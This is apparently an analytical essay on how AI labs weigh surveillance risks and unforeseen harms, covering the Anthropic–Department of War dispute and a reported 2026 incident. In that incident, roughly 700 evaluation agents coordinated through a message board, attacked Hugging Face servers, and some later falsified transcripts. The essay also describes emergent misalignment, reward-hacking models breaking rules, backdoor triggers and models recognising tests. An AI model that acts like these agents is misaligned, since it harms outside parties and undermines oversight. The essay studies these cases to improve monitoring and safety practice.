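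The lab could include such a danger in its total as a small probability of a large loss. If a government of 50 million people became able to suppress all opposition for 50 years, and this lowered each person's life satisfaction by one point throughout, the loss would be 2.5 billion WELLBYs. B's lead over C would disappear if B raised the probability of this by about one in 10,600. The lab can't estimate a probability that small, but it would be strange to assume it is zero.

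### When surveillance might prevent a catastrophe

Surveillance can also protect people. Eric Piza and colleagues (2019) reviewed 40 years of research on security cameras and found that crime fell by about 13% where authorities installed them, compared with similar places without them. The effect was clearest in car parks, and they found no significant effect on violent crime. But watching more people doesn't always help. An American government oversight board reported in 2014 that it could not identify any counterterrorism investigation in which the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records had made a concrete difference. The board did consider a more targeted programme aimed at foreigners valuable.

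Bostrom was fairly relaxed about surveillance in his 2017 paper on openness, but he made a much stronger case for it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials, for example, a few people out of billions would probably do it. Punishing them afterwards would be useless, so governments would have to stop almost every attempt in advance. Bostrom describes one way to do this, in which everyone wears cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious.

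He doesn't claim that the urn contains such a ball, and he warns that building the system would itself create a risk of tyranny. But the possible benefit is large. Monitoring that reduced the chance of an accident like the one in the example by 0.08 percentage points would be worth as much as B's lead over C.

The hypothesis gives the lab little reason to sell a police force an agent for reading ordinary messages, since nobody has yet invented a "black ball" technology that would destroy civilisation by default, and the police would use the agent for something else. Even someone who puts existential risk first may not favour more surveillance, because it could help a government become impossible to remove. Such a government might permanently destroy most of humanity's potential, which is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

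### Reasons to refuse the trade

Nozick's view of rights would forbid the lab from helping someone spy on innocent people, however many others would benefit. But most people would let the police read a murder suspect's messages if a judge had approved it. A sensible limit would therefore prohibit monitoring anyone unless there is reason to suspect that particular person and someone independent has approved it.

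The philosopher Philip Pettit offers another reason, which explains why surveillance can be wrong even if its victims never notice. He argues that people are unfree when somebody else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never uses it, just as a slave with a kind master is unfree. On this view, a government that can search everyone's messages dominates its citizens as soon as it gets that power, and the remedy is to put the power under the control of courts and voters.

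Supporters of small steps have their own reason to be cautious about surveillance. They rely on people noticing and correcting mistakes, and a government that can see opposition forming can stop those people. A lab could reasonably weigh the harm of an employer's snooping against its benefits, since employees can discover the snooping and a court can end it, while refusing anything that gives a government unchecked power to watch its critics.

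### Building, publishing and selling

The lab can contribute to surveillance in three ways. The simplest to judge is building a tool for it, such as a version of the agent that reads employees' messages and flags potential troublemakers. Such a tool is meant for watching people, so the lab knows it would be enabling surveillance and can refuse without giving up much else.

Publishing a method is harder to judge. A cheaper way to transcribe and summarise speech would help deaf people and journalists, but it would also help secret police. Suppose one analyst can follow 100 people. To watch 50 million people, a government would need 500,000 analysts, and paying each $40,000 a year would cost $20 billion. If AI could do the work for $2 a year per person watched, the cost would fall to $100 million. The government would also no longer need the cooperation of half a million people, any of whom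 might refuse or talk to a journalist. The lab can't put conditions on a published method, so it has to decide beforehand whether the benefits justify the danger, allowing for how soon others would have found the method anyway.

A lab can also sell a government general access to its model. Officials might use it to translate documents, answer letters and plan deliveries, and surveillance might be one use among thousands. Refusing the sale would prevent the other uses too, so labs try to prohibit the worst uses in the contract. Two labs tried this with the American military in 2026.

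### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the terms. The department could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were in place when the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn, the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

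*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) argues that existing law is not enough, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can automatically combine them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life" for a whole population. Amodei also thought current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

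Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. His under secretary, Emil Michael, later said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials would have to call it during an operation to ask for an exception. Such a requirement would be a serious objection to any supplier. People who want outsiders to decide might side with the department, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's directors. But Congress had never approved mass surveillance using purchased data, even though it had not prohibited it.

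On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he might designate it a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers who could sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he made formal on 3 March under two laws.

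Anthropic challenged both designations and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had broken one of the laws and had punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when contract negotiations failed (quoted in Reason, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

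*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. In the meantime, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation of* advises contractors to treat the remaining ban as in force despite the California ruling.

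The people Anthropic's limit was meant to protect received little attention in this litigation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, when the appeals court refused to suspend the ban in April, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with the military during a war.

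### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of the ban. It said it wanted to calm the dispute and that the military needed strong AI models. It asked the department to offer every lab the same terms and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the agreement's main clauses, including one that lets the department use the models "for all lawful purposes". This is close to the permission Anthropic had refused to give. The first version also prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, wording that could be read as allowing monitoring with some constraints. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, said this wording left legitimate questions unanswered, especially about new ways AI might enable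 legal surveillance.

On 2 March OpenAI announced stricter terms that bar the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with purchased personal data, the practice Amodei had warned about. The department also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled messages that week had only raised more questions about how far it would go along with the government.

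The new terms are an improvement, but their meaning can still be disputed. An analyst who collects Americans' messages while watching foreigners could say that the surveillance of Americans was unintentional. The limit also begins with the words "Consistent with applicable laws", so a court might decide that it prohibits little beyond what the law already does. OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they stand today, so later changes to those laws would not weaken it. But in the clauses OpenAI has published, only a directive on autonomous weapons has a date that clearly fixes which version applies.

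### Limits that a supplier can enforce

OpenAI criticised other labs for relying mainly on usage policies, and Judge Lin's findings support the criticism. She noted that Anthropic's limit on the department was purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce the limit technically or see how officials were using Claude, so it had to rely on the department's honesty.

OpenAI says it can check for prohibited uses itself, because its models run only in the cloud, where it can apply automated filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearance stay involved. This should work better than a written promise alone if the filters can recognise surveillance. But a request to summarise 200 people's travel records might come from an analyst planning troop movements or from one tracking protesters, and the filter may have only the request to go on.

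Technical limits also carry a legal risk. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*), so the department could reasonably worry that Claude would fail when needed. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority counted training restrictions into a model as manipulating it, whatever the supplier's motive. On that reading, a supplier can't enforce a limit that is only in the contract, and may be banned for building one into its product. OpenAI's filters could face the same objection if the department stopped accepting them. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company for openly building in safety restrictions.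 The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling could reach other contractors, such as a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

OpenAI agreed to terms with the department within hours of Anthropic's refusal, so the department still had a supplier. But OpenAI tightened those terms after public criticism, and the public might have paid much less attention if Anthropic had quietly signed. The refusal may therefore have protected some Americans by leading to stricter terms in OpenAI's contract, though nobody can show that it did.

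Neither company's surveillance limit protects people outside the United States, who make up about 96% of humanity. Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence, and OpenAI's clause covers only "U.S. persons and nationals". National defence can justify spying on a foreign army, but it is a poor reason to let a government profile millions of ordinary foreigners. A lab that promises to benefit all of humanity could prohibit profiling anyone who isn't individually under suspicion, wherever they live. It could also ask for an independent auditor with security clearance to inspect usage records, and for the right to suspend a single use without ending the whole contract. A government may refuse these terms, so the lab should avoid depending on any one government for more income than it can afford to lose.

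## Emergent system behaviour and harms nobody predicted

Emergent behaviour is behaviour that the developers of an AI system, or of several interacting systems, neither intended nor predicted. A lab can't describe the resulting harm in advance, whereas it can describe surveillance even if it can't put a price on it. But it can still ask how often its systems have surprised it, how bad the surprises were, and whether it would notice the next one in time to stop it.

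Unexpected behaviour and harms have different sources, and a lab needs different evidence about each. Training may teach a model something broader than the trainers intended. Agents that are harmless alone may cause harm together. Or an agent may work as planned while people adapt to it in ways that leave many of them worse off.

### A model trained on insecure code

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying code with security holes without mentioning them. When they asked it eight selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some called for AI to enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

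Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The apparent intention behind the code therefore seems to have mattered more than the code itself. Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and those researchers rated the actual results as very surprising.

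Within months, OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model associated with morally bad characters in its original training text. Training on bad code or wrong advice strengthened the pattern, and suppressing it improved the answers. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's original behaviour. One possible explanation is that a model can fit narrow bad examples more easily by imitating a generally bad character than by learning a special rule about code.

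A lab can now check for this surprise easily by asking a newly trained model about subjects far from its training task. If some of the clerical agent's training examples contained invented figures, for instance, the lab could test whether the agent had also become dishonest about other things. But nobody had the explanation until after the discovery, and the lab can't use it to predict the next surprise.

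Similar effects can follow when training rewards cheating. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), which relays reporting by Fortune, describes an experiment in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes in its tasks. The model then broke rules more often in new simulations. In one exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers.

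### Seven hundred agents

OpenAI's agents did this to a real company in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the lab was measuring how well several models could exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, and prove it had broken into a practice program by retrieving a hidden piece of data.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents that got stuck began leaving messages for one another in a shared software service. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI for six days to find out what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, exchanged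 more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, running code on dozens of its servers and obtaining a limited amount of private data.

OpenAI gives attempts to look up solutions as a main cause of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had the data they were supposed to retrieve, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

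Both accounts describe agents that noticed they were exceeding their instructions. Some refused to take part. One wrote that it should not harm real systems, then treated another agent's post of "GO" as permission and went ahead. OpenAI traces the unauthorised messages partly to training that taught agents to cooperate on shared tasks, and it also found that training had reinforced cheating. The interaction between agents therefore magnified behaviour that individual models had already learned.

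OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with an outage of the shared service in early July didn't know about the message board, so they had the service repaired and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs. OpenAI also had software that monitored its models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the break-in public.

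OpenAI paused some training afterwards and now monitors all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and requires a safety review before each new stage of development.

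Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July activity through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents entered Hugging Face. That was an easy test, since OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong. A new incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

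The investigators' numbers are approximate because they relied heavily on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. OpenAI has since recommended storing such records where no agent can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

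### When people adapt

A system can also cause harm without breaking any rules. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), studied a website where freelancers apply for jobs. Before language models, a tailored cover letter showed that an applicant had made an effort, and employers paid more to hire applicants who sent one. Once anyone could produce such a letter in seconds, employers could learn little from it. The researchers estimate that without this signal, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

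The clerical agent could have a similar effect on doctors' appointments. If 1,000 patients each need one appointment, and each patient's agent requests one at five clinics and later cancels four, the clinics have to handle 5,000 requests. Every agent has served its user well, but the clinics may respond by charging deposits, which poor patients can't easily afford.

The lab wouldn't discover this by testing the agent on its own computers. It might not discover it in a trial either, if the 20,000 users lived all over the country, because no clinic would notice a few extra requests. A trial with most of the patients in one town would be more informative.

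### Research as a candidate action

The July attack happened during testing, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. A lab that weighs benefits and harms only when it releases something would have missed this risk. Labs therefore need to assess training and testing in the same way.

In the example, withholding the agent (option D) is worth zero only if the lab's research is harmless. Testing the agent could itself cause the accident that would lose 300 million WELLBYs. A perfect safety test was worth 135,400 WELLBYs in the earlier calculation, so the lab should run it only if the test's chance of causing the accident is below about 0.045%.

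Tests of dangerous abilities are especially hard to justify in this way, because testers often remove safeguards to see what a model can do. OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT set-up could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during such tests. The July tests were probably more dangerous than serving the same model to customers, and they were a poor guide to how the customers' version would behave. But a lab still has a reason to run some of these tests, in much stronger isolation, because it can't learn what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model without removing the safeguards.

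### What clean tests can establish

Suppose a lab runs *n* independent trials and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high rate would make a clean record very unlikely. The rate at which it would happen only 5% of the time is called the 95% upper bound, and for large *n* it is about

*3 ÷ n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To support the estimate of 0.1% for option B, access through the lab's servers, the lab needs about 3,000 clean trials. The estimate of 0.005% for option C, access for vetted institutions only, needs about 60,000. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

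The lab could choose between B and C with fewer trials. B is better than C if B's chance of an accident is below about 0.18%, and about 1,650 trials without an accident would rule out a rate that high.

These numbers are too small, because the 0.1% is the chance of an accident during a whole year with 20 million users, and each trial would have to reproduce such a year. If every user gives the agent one task a day, that is 7.3 billion tasks per trial. If any single task could cause the accident, and all were equally risky, the lab would need about 22 trillion clean tasks to support the same estimate. No lab can run that many, so the lab has to rely partly on arguments about why an accident is unlikely.

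The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the lab runs each of 30 tasks 100 times and the agent always does the same thing on the same task, the lab has only 30 independent trials and a bound of about 10%. Testing agents separately shows little about how they behave together. With 1,200 agents there are about 720,000 possible pairs, not counting larger groups.

The problem is worse if a model recognises tests. If it recognises 90% of them and always behaves well when it does, then only 300 of 3,000 clean trials are informative, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises all of them, the lab learns nothing about its behaviour elsewhere. Betley and colleagues trained one version of their model to write insecure code only when a request contained a particular phrase. About half of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when the phrase was present, compared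 with fewer than one in 1,000 when it was absent, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have seen almost nothing wrong. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI now recommends tracking how often models recognise tests and setting a level at which work must stop.

Finally, customers may use the agent for things the lab never tested. Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A model's abilities also change when customers connect it to other software. An agent that passed every test on handling letters and diaries could behave differently once an office gives it access to the payroll.

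### Writing down what could go wrong

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose adapting a method from terrorism insurance to identify some unimagined harms so that a lab can estimate them. The American government asks insurers how much they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over a particular part of Atlanta, although this has never happened. For AI, one team would write equally detailed stories about possible disasters. A separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers would combine the estimates, for example into an expected loss like the one the lab calculated for the accident.

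In one possible scenario, the clerical agent's requests overwhelm the booking systems of a country's hospitals. If underwriters put the yearly chance of this at 1% under B and the loss at 10 million WELLBYs, the expected loss is 100,000 WELLBYs, and B's value falls from 300,000 to 200,000. If C avoided this danger, B would still be worth more than C after a second scenario with the same expected loss, but not after a third.

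Carpenter and colleagues want the stories to be rich in detail about causes and possible remedies, which helps underwriters see what would have to go wrong. But detail can mislead them. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another judged the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although a break after an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. This is a good reason to keep the writers and the underwriters apart, as Carpenter and colleagues recommend. It also suggests that underwriters should see a short version of each story as well as the long one.

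The lab will fail to foresee some harms, but it can allow for them with a safety margin. If unforeseen harms add more than about 35% to each option's known harms, C ranks above B. But unforeseen benefits might add just as much, so the lab needs a reason to include a margin only for harms. One reason is that it has probably looked harder for benefits, which help it attract users and donors. Another is that it can adopt an unexpected benefit later but may be unable to undo an unexpected disaster.

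### Counting near misses

The lab can base its margin on evidence if it records surprises that did little harm. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates how often something entirely new will turn up. The probability that the next incident will be of a kind never seen before is about

*number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of incidents*

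If a lab has logged 80 incidents, and 12 of them were each the only one of their kind, about 15% of future incidents should be of a kind the lab hasn't seen. This estimate assumes that future systems will resemble past ones, so it will probably be too low for a much more capable model. It also doesn't measure how bad a new kind of incident would be.

Outsiders can't yet do this calculation for the leading labs. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported 80 or more losses of control to the state, more than it had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. OpenAI said on X that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and, ideally, have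 independent researchers investigate the worst ones.

A lab that reports more incidents will look more dangerous than one that hides them. American aviation reduced this problem in 1976 by having pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and by waiving penalties for most of those who report an honest mistake. AI has no equivalent system. Wijk and colleagues admit they knew their report might discourage labs from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their wording, though they stand by their conclusions.

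### Safety cases and stopping rules

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that safety cases come from other safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to the development of AI as well as its release. After the July attack, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that rewards a model for its results. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because OpenAI doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

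A safety case can help with a harm nobody has described, because it lists the assumptions that safety depends on. A case for the July tests would have had to state that the agents could not communicate or reach the internet. A team saw them doing both in late May. That would have invalidated the case and given OpenAI a reason to stop, even if it did not foresee an attack on Hugging Face.

But a safety case can also be a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. To guard against such complacency, Barrett and colleagues suggest that the person making the decision write down what she doesn't understand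 about the system and whether it matters.

The lab also needs to decide in advance on a stopping rule, including what will make it halt and who can order the halt. For example, the lab might stop any test in which an agent does something that the safety case rules out. Such a rule can cause too many false alarms. If one run in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 99% of dangerous runs and 1% of safe ones, only about 1% of its alarms are real. Staff will soon be tempted to ignore the alarms. According to Business Today, OpenAI tries to avoid this by having other AI models review a suspicious run before the system alerts a person.

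### The objection that anyone can imagine a disaster

A critic of the clerical agent can always imagine another catastrophe, and the lab can never prove that all of them are impossible, so this kind of objection could block any technology. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero even though agents attacked his company, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Exame points out that this is a personal judgment, and that measuring failures like the one in July doesn't produce a rate for future catastrophes.

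Carpenter and colleagues reply that their method also restrains excessive pessimism, because people give an implausible story a low probability once they have to spell out its steps. The lab should also apply the method to withholding the agent. Besides imagining the agent jamming hospitals, teams can imagine a hospital without it losing an urgent referral among thousands of letters. A story should count against a release only to the extent that the release makes the harm it describes more likely.

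This answers the objection when the underwriters can estimate the probabilities at least roughly. It works less well for extreme losses. A scenario that destroys 1.6 trillion WELLBYs, the value of everyone now alive in the earlier calculation, cancels B's lead over C if B raises its probability by about one in 6.8 million, which no underwriter can distinguish from zero. For such scenarios, the lab could reasonably ask for some evidence that the steps are possible, such as an experiment or a near miss, before letting them determine its decision. The lab would then sometimes act too late, but without this requirement any imagined catastrophe could stop its work.

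### How the four views would respond

A lab that adds up benefits and harms can include scenarios and a margin for surprises, and it would also have to count the cost of its tests. The danger is that it will count a harm nobody has imagined as zero, as tends to happen with any item that has no evidence.

Fixed limits have an advantage here because they can require a precaution without specifying the harm it prevents. OpenAI's new policy of training without live internet access is an example. If the company had required monitoring on every test, including internal ones, it would probably have caught the July agents in time. But somebody has to think of the right precaution, and even a lab with a long list of precautions may miss the one it needs.

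Hugging Face bore much of the harm and had no say, which is an argument for letting outsiders decide. Outsiders also have less reason to explain away a warning. But METR's investigators arrived after the attack, and a citizens' panel would have had little chance of predicting it. An outside body could do more good by setting the rules for tests that might affect other people and by receiving near-miss reports directly.

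Small steps seem to be the best way to handle surprises, but the lab has to take them in research as well as release. It could run 100 agents before running tens of thousands, and investigate anything odd before adding more. Some group behaviour might appear only at the larger scale, so a first step without problems would not prove that the system is safe. In OpenAI's case, people noticed something odd, but the company carried on because the warning didn't reach the right managers.

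To compare the four views, labs would need to record predictions as well as incidents. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack "absolutely wild". Such reactions are useful, but forecasts are better evidence of what experts expected. Before each large test or release, supporters of each view could write down what they would do and how likely they think various incidents are. If serious incidents mostly came from dangers that forecasters had listed but badly underestimated, better estimates would have helped most. If they mostly followed a decision to waive a known precaution, that would favour fixed limits. If they mostly followed outside warnings that staff had dismissed, that would favour outside control, and if they were mostly harms that nobody had listed but monitors caught early, that would favour small steps.

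Labs could also compare their less dangerous tests fairly by choosing at random which ones get an additional precaution. If 2% of ordinary tests led to an unauthorised action and the precaution halved that rate, about 2,300 tests in each group would probably be enough to show the difference. Financiarul reports that companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at once, so a large lab could run that many tests quickly. The lab would have to count delays and abandoned projects as well as incidents, or the view that stopped the most research would always appear to do best.
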